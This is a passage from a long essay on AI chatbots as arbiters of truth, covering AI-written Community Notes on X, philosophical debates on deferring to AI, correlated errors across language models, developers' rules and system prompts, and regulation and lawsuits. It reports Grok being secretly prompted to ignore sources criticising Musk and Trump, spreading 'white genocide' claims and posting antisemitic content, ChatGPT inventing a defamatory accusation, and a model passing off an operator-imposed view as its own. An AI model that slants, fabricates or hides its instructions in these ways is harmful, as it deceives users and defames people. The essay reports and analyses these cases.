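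Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that had met every condition of the main model except the 0.40 threshold. About a third had ratings good enough that they would pass if they received more like them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

To save volunteers' time, the Community Writer deletes its own notes when a model predicts that they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. The system uses ratings efficiently, producing 52% of displayed notes with 22% of all ratings. But deleting notes early means that a model's prediction sometimes replaces the volunteers' decision.

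In February 2026, X also tried to involve people more closely by introducing Collaborative Notes, in which an LLM drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the LLM decides which suggestions to use. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the revisions improved the notes' scores. Still, X displayed only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones.

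A shortage of raters is one likely reason. The typical collaborative note had 5 raters, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human one. Only 41% of people who rated a first draft came back to rate the second. Those who took part were also more experienced and more politically polarised than other raters. About 5% of the suggestions were objections to using AI for notes at all.

Li and colleagues foresaw that AI could overwhelm the raters. They proposed grouping near-identical notes so that volunteers rate only one note per group, and reusing approved notes when the same claim appears in a new post. Reuse would let volunteers' ratings of one note cover several posts, but someone would still have to check that the old note fits each new post.

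Another option is to require fewer ratings. Laprevotte tested a rule that would display a note once its ratings were at least as strong, on several measures, as those of five notes that X had already displayed. Applied to notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule would have added 35,945 notes to those displayed. X sometimes asks people to rate randomly chosen notes, and these raters liked the added notes about as much as the notes that X displayed but the rule would have left out.

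But a lower bar is easier to manipulate. In Laprevotte's tests of the current system, a single established account could block 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could get only 4.0% of their targets displayed. With the new rule added, one account could block only 5.6%, but five could get 17.7% displayed. Li and colleagues recommend checking that each rater is a real and separate person, and limiting the influence of accounts that coordinate. Community Notes systems already do some of this. These safeguards will matter more if X lowers the bar, because the current system's slowness helps protect it from false notes.

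## Why worry about one trusted source if it is usually right?

Having many people approve each correction, as Community Notes does, is slow. It would be much simpler for people to believe a chatbot that is right more often than they are. Some philosophers argue that this would also be rational.

### The case for letting an authority decide

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2014) starts from people's trust in themselves. Nobody can check their own memory and reasoning without using them, so everyone must partly trust them. Other people have the same abilities, so trusting only oneself would be inconsistent. And on many subjects, somebody else is more likely to be right.

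Zagzebski concludes that if I judge an authority more likely than I am to reach the truth, the authority's belief should replace my own reasons rather than just count alongside them. Philosophers call this the pre-emption thesis. Zagzebski thinks it is compatible with autonomy, because people still decide for themselves whom to trust.

The usual argument for pre-emption is based on track records, as Jäger's survey *Epistemic Authority* (2022) explains. Suppose a chatbot is right about 90% of true-or-false claims, a man is right about 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If he always accepts the chatbot's answer, he will be right 90% of the time. The chatbot is right in six out of seven of their disagreements, so if he sticks to his own view in a random quarter of them, he will be right only 82.5% of the time.

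But people don't choose at random when to disagree. A woman may have a kidney disease that she never mentioned to the chatbot, which gives her a good reason to doubt its advice about a painkiller. Jäger argues that laypeople sometimes have good reasons that an authority lacks, because authorities are not omniscient. Defenders of pre-emption reply that an authority has usually considered a layperson's reasons already, so anyone who adds them again is counting them twice. This is a fair reply to the man whose aunt ate apricot seeds, because doctors know that people sometimes recover after taking useless remedies. It doesn't apply to the woman, because the chatbot's advice didn't take her kidney disease into account.

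Pre-emption is also risky for people who pick the wrong authority. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book, quotes the condition that if the authority had believed the opposite, the follower would have had reason to believe it too. Jennifer Lackey notes that someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge their leaders to be the best guides to the truth. Jäger answers that such leaders are not real authorities, because they don't know more, but admits that this doesn't help people choose better ones. Lackey concludes in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that people should neither always replace their own reasons with the authority's view nor always add that view to them.

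### Can an AI be an authority?

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems can be "artificial epistemic authorities". Lange writes in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) that this depends on what counts as an authority. Some philosophers think an authority must have beliefs and be able to explain them, and current AI may not meet that standard. Hauswald thinks an authority only has to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, which an AI can be. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues against this view on the grounds that accurate predictions don't amount to genuine expertise.

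Accepting an AI as an authority doesn't settle how far to defer to it. Hauswald himself has rejected pre-emption, and so has Lange, who thinks the standard objections to it are even stronger for AI. Listeners can tell to be careful when a human expert hesitates or contradicts themselves, but an AI often gives no such sign. Its good record can also lead users to assume that it has considered everything they know.

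Lange suggests treating an AI's answer as one weighty reason among others. People should defer to it unless the question falls outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable, the AI shows signs of bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or they know something that its answer probably doesn't take into account.

This is sensible advice, but it would be hard for the man with the apricot seeds to follow, because he probably doesn't know whether anyone has tested the chatbot on cancer remedies. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) discussed how a novice can decide which of two experts to believe. He suggested looking at how well each one answers the other's arguments, whether other experts agree, what credentials they have, whether they have something to gain, and how often they have been right before.

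These clues work less well with chatbots. Almost any chatbot can argue fluently, and someone who asks only one doesn't hear a rival's arguments. A track record would be more useful, but users seldom find out whether an answer was right, and error rates differ a lot between subjects. Goldman also warned that agreement is weak evidence if it isn't independent. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are.

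### Withholding evidence for people's own good

Goldman also defended some epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with people's inquiries, without consulting them, to make their beliefs more accurate. *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Value* describes one of his main examples, the rules of evidence in American criminal trials. Judges keep certain evidence from jurors, such as hearsay or details of the defendant's past crimes, because jurors might give it too much weight.

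A chatbot that answers a question is not paternalistic in this sense, because the user asked for the answer and receives more evidence. A platform that hides posts because an AI judged them false is more like Goldman's judge. The same argument could justify hiding posts if it left readers with truer beliefs. But a lawyer can object when a judge excludes evidence, and a higher court can review the decision. Readers of a filtered feed usually have no such safeguard.

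Hiding misleading evidence can also lead people to make mistakes on other questions. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, argues that a person's beliefs are so closely connected that interfering with one can distort their reasoning about others. Suppose a platform hides true reports of a rare vaccine side effect because readers tend to overestimate the risk. Readers may then judge the vaccine's safety more accurately, but a reader who develops the side effect is less likely to recognise it. Joshi concludes that paternalists need to know far more than they usually do. Before hiding a post, an AI would need to know whether it is misleading, what else its readers believe, and what they might use the information for.

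### Eleven checkers or one

Even if it is rational for each person to trust a reliable chatbot, it may be bad for society if everyone trusts the same one.

Suppose eleven people check claims independently, each is right 80% of the time, and they go with the majority. The majority is wrong only when at least six of them are wrong about the same claim, which happens for about 12 claims in 1,000. If all eleven instead rely on the same chatbot, and it is also right 80% of the time, they are all wrong whenever it is, so the group gets about 200 claims in 1,000 wrong.

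The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem behind this calculation in 1785. The benefit comes from comparing answers. If the eleven people never compared answers, each would still be wrong 20% of the time, but they would be wrong about different things, so someone could notice the mistakes.

Sharing a source also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose a million voters ask for the registration deadline, and any answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. If each voter used an independent source, about 10,000 would get the wrong date at every election. If they all relied on one shared answer, everyone would get the wrong date in about one election in a hundred, and nobody would in the rest. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a million voters missing the deadline at once would do far more damage to an election. But someone would probably notice such a large mistake, and the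 company could correct it for everyone.

### Would it help to ask several chatbots?

People who ask chatbots from different companies regain less independence than they might expect, because the chatbots often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

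| Measurement | If mistakes were unrelated | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer (Kim and colleagues, 71 models) | 33% | 60% |
| The majority of nine models is right (Kohli) | about 94% | 72% |
| The nine models agree unanimously but are wrong (Kohli, share of unanimous verdicts) | about 0.02% | 9.1% |

The best single model in Kohli's test was right 71.8% of the time, so the other eight added almost nothing. Kohli also calculated that the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The formula is 9 / (1 + 8r), where r is the average correlation between two models' errors, which was 0.39.

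People also make the same mistakes as each other, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people was equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people read differently, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable interpretations.

Companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, which probably explains a good deal of the overlap in their errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As chatbots improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

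A second chatbot is still worth asking. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts 20% of false claims and their mistakes are unrelated, both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In 15 openly available models, the correlation between errors in written answers was about 0.25. With that correlation, both accept 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8%. The second model would then reject 60% of the false claims that the first accepted, instead of 80%.

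Using a second model from a different family made little difference. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, same-family and mixed-family pairs both accepted roughly 8–10% of the false claims.

Asking more models can't help when they all get the question wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). Any method that picks one of the models' answers, including a vote, could therefore solve at most about 95% of these problems.

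Predictions show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction. Spiro found no clear sign that people on the forecasting site Metaculus had picked up the models' errors. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, and the people studied were unusually skilled forecasters.

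These results make agreement between chatbots less reassuring. Perplexity's model agreed with about four-fifths of Grok's clear verdicts on X, but some of those verdicts may have been mistakes that both models made. Wedgewood Polls invented its survey data, and a second chatbot searching the same web could easily have repeated the same numbers.

### Agreeing too soon

Errors last longer if they stop people from looking for better answers. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with computer models of scientific communities, for example in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In such a model, doctors might have to choose between an old drug that cures 50% of patients and a new one that cures 55%, though nobody knows this yet. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug looks better, then updates their beliefs based on their own patients' results and those of the doctors they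 talk to.

Early results can be misleading. If ten patients take the new drug, there is about a 10% chance that three or fewer will recover. If every doctor hears about this, they may all return to the old drug, and nobody will collect the evidence that would reveal the mistake. If only some hear about it, the others keep prescribing the new drug and may find out that it works. In Zollman's simulations, closely connected communities agreed faster but were more likely to settle on the worse option.

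Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

A popular chatbot could have the same effect as a closely connected community, because it can give everyone the same verdict on the same day. This matters most for scientists, journalists and others who produce new evidence, and less for the man with the apricot seeds, who wasn't going to run a clinical trial. Slow agreement also harms some patients, who get the worse drug while the doctors disagree. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later showed that slow agreement helps mainly when the options are hard to tell apart.

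### Mill's argument for dissent

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave more reasons to preserve disagreement. "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility," he wrote, because people who suppress an opinion deny everyone else the chance to discover that it is right. An opinion that is mostly wrong may also contain part of the truth. And Mill thought that people who never hear even a completely false opinion defended will forget why they reject it, and will hold the truth as a "dead dogma".

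One objection is that everyone has to act on beliefs that might be wrong. Mill agreed, but he distinguished between relying on a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it and relying on it while forbidding such attempts. By this standard, we can trust a chatbot's verdict more if people are free to challenge it.

A chatbot that answers questions doesn't silence anyone, and Mill would probably have approved of one that argues with conspiracy theorists. His argument applies more directly to platforms that hide posts. But disagreement can fade without censorship. If people who used to argue about vaccines all ask a chatbot and accept its answer, critics can still publish, but few people will read them.

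### Whoever controls the source

A single trusted source also gives its owner power, because someone who controls the flow of evidence can influence what other people believe. *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who can tell people that the dog is called Buffy, or withhold the name and discourage others from revealing it.

This power grows as more people rely on one source. Someone who wanted to slant what the readers of twenty independent newspapers learn about a lawsuit would have to win over twenty editors, but adding a sentence to a chatbot's system prompt might be enough to slant its answers to as many people. Velez and colleagues' side experiment on social media showed that such an instruction can shift opinions.

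### Correct answers that teach little

Someone can also hold a correct belief without understanding it. Jäger describes understanding as seeing how the parts of a subject fit together, including how strongly each reason counts for or against a conclusion. Good teachers want pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, not just take the teacher's word for the answer.

Suppose the man with the apricot seeds later hears that vinegar cured his cousin's cancer. If he remembers that his aunt's surgery could explain her recovery, he can ask what other treatment his cousin had, but if he remembers only that apricot seeds don't work, he will have to ask the chatbot again. In Rani and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot's help did not make people better at judging new items on their own, which suggests this is a real problem. But the debunking dialogues give reasons, so they may teach people more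 than a bare verdict would.

Correct answers can also be narrow. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked leading models to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When asked to write about a famous physicist, they named only about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. A student who sees only Euclid's proof misses the techniques used in the others.

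In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) had 27 models write about 155 topics and measured how varied their claims were. Variety had increased substantially over three years, and giving models web sources increased it further, but every model still offered less variety than the top 40 Google results. Some of the extra claims on the web are probably false, so more variety isn't always better.

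Some researchers fear "knowledge collapse", in which people get most of their information from AI systems that pass on a shrinking share of what humans know. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that using a variety of models reduces this risk.

### What would people rely on instead?

People have always depended on a few sources. Jäger quotes the writer C.S. Lewis's claim that 99% of what we believe is "believed on authority". Before the internet, many people had one local newspaper, a few television channels and one doctor. Someone who used to get all their medical advice from a single video channel loses no independence by switching to a chatbot and probably gains accuracy, but a person who used to compare three newspapers may lose more than they gain.

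Chatbots may also bring expert opinion to people who would never otherwise encounter it. The philosopher Dan Williams argues this in a 2026 essay on the blog Conspicuous Cognition. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports his view that social media helped populists mainly by exposing voters to views that elites reject, and that chatbots are now moving opinion back towards the expert consensus. Williams also thinks chatbots present expert opinion in a form people enjoy, according to AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus*. Many people who would not read a review of clinical trials will chat with a chatbot about apricot seeds.

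Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to gather facts scientifically and explain them to citizens and officials. Hvylya notes that, unlike those bureaus, the companies behind chatbots pursue profit. That could pull them away from expert opinion, since participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments gave better ratings to an AI that misled them.

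Expert opinion is usually a better guide than a relative's anecdote, so wider access to it would be a large benefit. But a chatbot that repeats expert opinion also repeats the experts' mistakes, and patients using one in 1975 would have read that bacteria don't cause ulcers.

Refusing to correct false beliefs can also harm people. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether apricot seeds cure cancer, and it won't say because its owner doesn't want to influence so many people. He then has only his aunt's story that they do. If he eats the seeds, the refusal has done as much harm as a wrong answer would have, although nobody will record it as an error. Critics of a single trusted source therefore have to show that people would do better without it, not just that it has faults.

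### How much depends on the error rate?

The worry about shared errors shrinks as chatbots improve. A single chatbot that is right 99% of the time does slightly better than the majority of the eleven checkers. Zollman's problem should shrink too, because there would be fewer wrong answers to settle on. But researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers they know. The next mistake like the one about ulcers will concern a question that everyone thinks is settled, so a high test score won't rule it out.

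Mill's argument depends partly on the error rate. An infallible chatbot would never silence a true opinion, but people could still forget the reasons for what they believe. Jäger's point about understanding would also still apply. How much this matters depends on the subject. A passenger doesn't need to understand why a train leaves at 9:14, but a patient choosing between two treatments needs to understand why one is recommended.

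The danger of capture grows as chatbots become more accurate. People will rely more on a chatbot that is nearly always right and check it less, which makes control over it more valuable. The owner can still change the system prompt of a chatbot with a good record, and tests of average accuracy could easily miss the change. An otherwise perfect chatbot would still be 99.99% accurate if its owner falsified one answer in 10,000, always about a lawsuit against the company.

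## Who decides what a chatbot treats as true, and to whom do they answer?

What a chatbot treats as true depends on a series of decisions, most of which its developer (the company that builds the model) made before the user asked anything. An owner who wanted to falsify one answer in 10,000 would have several ways to do it.

### From training data to answer

When the man asks about apricot seeds, the answer depends first on the text the model learned from. The developer chooses this text, which probably includes medical reviews as well as websites that sell the seeds as medicine. In June 2025 Elon Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that people replied that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions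 of unexplained deaths. We don't know which replies xAI used, if any.

The developer then adjusts the model with feedback. People, or another AI following written instructions, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the model learns to give more answers like the preferred ones. If human raters prefer reassuring answers, the model will learn to give more of them.

Some developers also write rules for how the model should behave and train it to follow them. The system prompt comes after training and is much easier to change, because new instructions take effect without retraining. If the chatbot searches the web, its answer also depends on which pages the search finds.

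| Stage | Who decides | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | A general description |
| Feedback | The developer, through human raters or another AI | A general account of the method |
| Written rules | The developer | The full text from Anthropic and OpenAI, though not every internal policy |
| System prompt | The developer, or a business that builds a product on the model | Anthropic's prompts for its own apps, and some of xAI's |
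| Search sources | The developer, the search engine and whoever publishes web pages | The links, if the answer includes any |

A system prompt is plain text that anyone can read, so it would be easy to publish. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published theirs. Anthropic's published prompts cover Claude's website and mobile apps, but not the versions that other businesses build into their own products. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that they also leave out descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

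Outsiders sometimes learn more than a company has chosen to publish. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training and published the full text in January 2026.

A company can use a system prompt to make a chatbot's answers more accurate. In August 2026, Willison quoted a passage from Claude Opus 5's prompt about a suspension related to export controls that happened after the model's training data ended. The passage stops Claude from wrongly denying the suspension. Under it, Claude is also supposed to describe the matter fairly, without personal opinions, and refer users to a statement from Anthropic, which was involved in the dispute. The instruction seems reasonable, but a company could use a similar one to make its own version of events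 the standard answer. Anthropic published this one, so people can judge it for themselves.

### The companies' own rules on truth

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that because Claude "is talking with a large number of people at once", nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic still wants Claude to say when a claim is false, but also to help people weigh evidence for themselves and to avoid "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views".

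Anthropic also bars Claude from creating false impressions through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis", so Claude should not tell the man that doctors tested a drug made from amygdalin without adding that the drug didn't work. Claude may explain what a tarot card means without questioning tarot, because the context makes clear that Claude isn't vouching for it. Anthropic asks for more care with alternative medicine, where a mistaken belief can cause harm.

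Under another rule, Claude should match its confidence to the evidence, even when this conflicts with "official scientific or government bodies". This could help when the official view is wrong, as it once was about stomach ulcers. But a model that disagrees with a health agency can also be wrong, and the agency usually knows more.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT. For factual questions, OpenAI wants answers to emphasise the positions with "the strongest scientific support". The model may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but by default it should not "try to persuade the user". In most of the experiments, the debunking chatbots were told to persuade. This difference may not matter much, because *Just the Facts* found that an AI told to inform people changed their minds about as much as one told to persuade them.

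The two companies differ more over what a business building on their models can change. OpenAI treats honesty and objectivity as defaults that a business can override with an explicit instruction. In one of its examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks what it believes, the model gives that view as its own, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic does not allow a business to make Claude provide "false information that could deceive the user", though the business can have it withhold some information. OpenAI's separate usage policies narrow this gap by forbidding some forms of deception.

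For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI makes a stronger promise in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), pledging never to use system messages "to intentionally compromise objectivity". People can't check this directly unless OpenAI publishes those messages. They can test ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI has released a set of tests for this purpose, but a small sample of questions would probably miss a slant on only a few subjects.

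xAI has published less about its reasoning and more of its actual instructions. The first prompts it released, in May 2025, told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", according to The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. In July the company added an instruction to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". An unofficial copy of a prompt from later that month, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), allows "politically incorrect" claims if they have good empirical support. It also lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a political question.

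Scepticism is useful if it applies equally to all sources. An instruction to distrust the media in particular could lead a model to discount accurate reporting and give too much weight to other sources, which for Grok include posts on X. Grok still relied heavily on mainstream sources when Mantzarlis examined its answers in 2026.

Employees write and approve all of these rules. At OpenAI, anyone in the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI also collects public comments and has made many changes in response. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, who wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, expect it to keep changing "in important ways". Both companies admit that their models don't always follow the rules. Publishing the rules lets critics point out a bad rule or a model that breaks a good one, but critics have nowhere to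 appeal if the company ignores them.

### What happened when Grok's instructions changed

A new instruction can quickly change a chatbot's answers. In February 2025, users asked Grok to explain its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation on X, and found that it had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Czopek recounts that Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI had reversed the change once users pointed it out.

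On 14 May 2025, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. There is no evidence that South Africa has organised or sponsored killings of white farmers. The next day, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process.

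xAI promised further checks and began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It did not disclose what had happened to the people responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

People noticed the change because Grok brought up South Africa in answers about baseball. If it had discussed South Africa only when asked, they might have taken its answers for ordinary summaries of the evidence. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot, which argued only when the subject came up naturally, made its users just slightly more suspicious.

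The July incident was worse. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", and that weekend the company added the instructions about biased media and politically incorrect claims to its public prompts. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, called itself "MechaHitler" and recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

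xAI gave a fuller account a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. An update on the night of 7 July had brought back some old instructions, and they stayed in use for 16 hours. The company ran experiments on the wording and identified three instructions as the cause. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. When a post was hateful, Grok matched it.

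None of these instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, so a reviewer might have approved them before the update. Reading a prompt can reveal a deliberate bias, like the February instruction about Musk and Trump, but finding side effects like these requires testing how the model behaves.

The public couldn't have reviewed the instruction about offending people. Willison found that it was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts, even though the company had promised in May to publish them. xAI again promised to post the new prompt, but in September 2026 its GitHub page still gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update. The public copies were probably out of date, though xAI may have left Grok's instructions unchanged for ten months.

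xAI apologised for Grok's posts and said it had removed the old instructions and restructured the entire system, but the incident had few other consequences. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* mentions a complaint to the European Commission about Grok's insults to Polish politicians. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan. xAI did not reply when the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact asked what it was doing about hate speech. On 14 July, six days after the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

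### What governments demand

Governments can also influence a chatbot's answers by refusing to buy it. Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means not favouring "ideological dogmas". The order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion.

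In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing rules by March 2026. Agencies also have to ask sellers for documents about the model and a way for users to report bad answers. A company that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

A government is entitled to want accurate software, and the order lets companies show that they are neutral by disclosing system prompts and test results. But the officials who judge neutrality work for a president with strong views on the subjects in question. The order doesn't apply to chatbots for the public, though a company might find it easier to adjust one model for everyone than keep a separate version for the government.

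China directly regulates generative AI offered to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that undermines the state. Developers of chatbots that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard calls for them to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a separate set of questions the model should refuse to answer.

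OpenAI's Model Spec lists a refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre as a violation. In China, the same refusal would help a developer comply with the law.

Chinese developers are more accountable than American ones in the sense that a regulator can question them, judge their conduct and shut down their service. But this does not make their chatbots more truthful about the government, because the regulator is part of it. Accountability helps people get accurate answers only if whoever judges the company wants them to.

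The European Union mostly regulates how companies manage risks, and leaves the content of most answers to the companies. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess serious risks. A voluntary code of practice helps companies show that they comply. Companies that sign it must report how they intend a model to behave, including its system prompt, according to a measure quoted by the Future of Life Institute. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so regulators can see a prompt that the public can't. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

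The Digital Services Act requires large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and this duty applies to Grok where it is part of X. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly because its blue check marks could deceive users about who was behind an account. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's plan to fix the problems (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X still wanted a court to annul the decision, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support its case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

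The Commission is also investigating Grok, but over sexualised images rather than false claims. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. Almost everyone agrees that such images are harmful. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks what regulators could achieve with more contested content if they can't enforce the law here. Before fining a company for a chatbot's answer about a war or a vaccine, a regulator would have to show that the answer was wrong. Even if the regulator was right, it would be accused of censorship.

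### Why the state should not be the arbiter either

Governments have a stake in many of the claims people want to check, such as how many civilians an air strike killed or whether an election was fair. Officials with the power to punish companies for false answers could also use it to punish them for embarrassing answers. Turkey's government responded to Grok's insults to protect its president, although Grok's other posts that week had given people much better reasons to complain.

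The threat of punishment can change a chatbot's answers. If a wrong answer about vaccines might bring a large fine and a refusal carries no penalty, a company will make its chatbot refuse, even when it could help. A government that people trust may also lose the next election, and its powers would then pass to one they don't trust.

One objection is that this leaves the decision with the companies, which nobody elected. Musk can change what Grok tells people about South Africa more easily than most governments could, and voters can't remove him. Another objection is that states already decide what is true in fraud trials and libel cases, and few people think they should stop.

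Courts are a better model than a ministry that decides which answers are acceptable. A court considers a particular statement after someone complains and hears evidence from both sides, and the loser can usually appeal. Governments can also require a company to disclose its chatbot's instructions or test the chatbot, without dictating its answers. The arguments against official verdicts are therefore much weaker when applied to regulation in general.

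### Who can sue over a false answer?

In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for the company.

The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it could make mistakes and he soon established that the story was false. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, and that Walters had suffered no damage because the journalist never published the claim.

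This result is sensible for someone who checked the answer, but most people don't check. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a warning icon alone did not make people trust false answers less. If courts treat such warnings as a strong defence, companies could escape responsibility for errors their users still believe.

A Hamburg court was stricter in September 2025. Grok had posted a false claim on X that taxpayers funded Campact, a German campaign group. In a preliminary ruling, the court treated the post as xAI's own statement and ordered the company not to repeat it.

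The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, after its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They settled in August, so no court ruled on how the error had happened or whether Meta had been careless. As part of the settlement, Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI, which gave one political activist a say in how a widely used chatbot handles politics. In October, Starbuck sued Google over false claims by its AI models, including accusations of sexual assault.

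Defamation law protects people's reputations, so it does not help with most false beliefs. If a chatbot tells a user that apricot seeds cure cancer, it hasn't defamed anyone. The user could try to sue over the harm to their health, but they would have to prove that the answer caused it. Nobody can sue over a wrong date for a massacre, or over a slightly misleading answer about a tax, even if a million people were misled.

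### How fact-checkers answer for their verdicts

Professional fact-checkers also tell large audiences what is true, and many follow a code of principles from the International Fact-Checking Network. The code requires them to hold all sides to the same standard, publish their sources and methods, disclose who funds them, and correct mistakes openly. Outside assessors examine an organisation's work before the network accepts it, and readers can complain to the network if they think a member has broken the code.

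Czopek's PolitiFact article on Grok names the journalist who wrote it and the researcher who helped, and ends with a list of dozens of interviews, posts and news reports. A reader who thinks the article is unfair to Musk can look up those sources. By contrast, Wack and Warren found that most of Grok's fact-checks don't name a source.

The table applies Bovens's definition of accountability to the companies and to fact-checkers.

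| Who is accountable, and for what | Who can demand an explanation | Who can judge | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer, for its rules and prompts | Journalists and users can ask, but the company need not answer | The public, informally | Bad publicity and lost customers |
| A developer, for a defamatory answer | The person it concerns, through a court | A court | Damages or an order not to repeat the claim |
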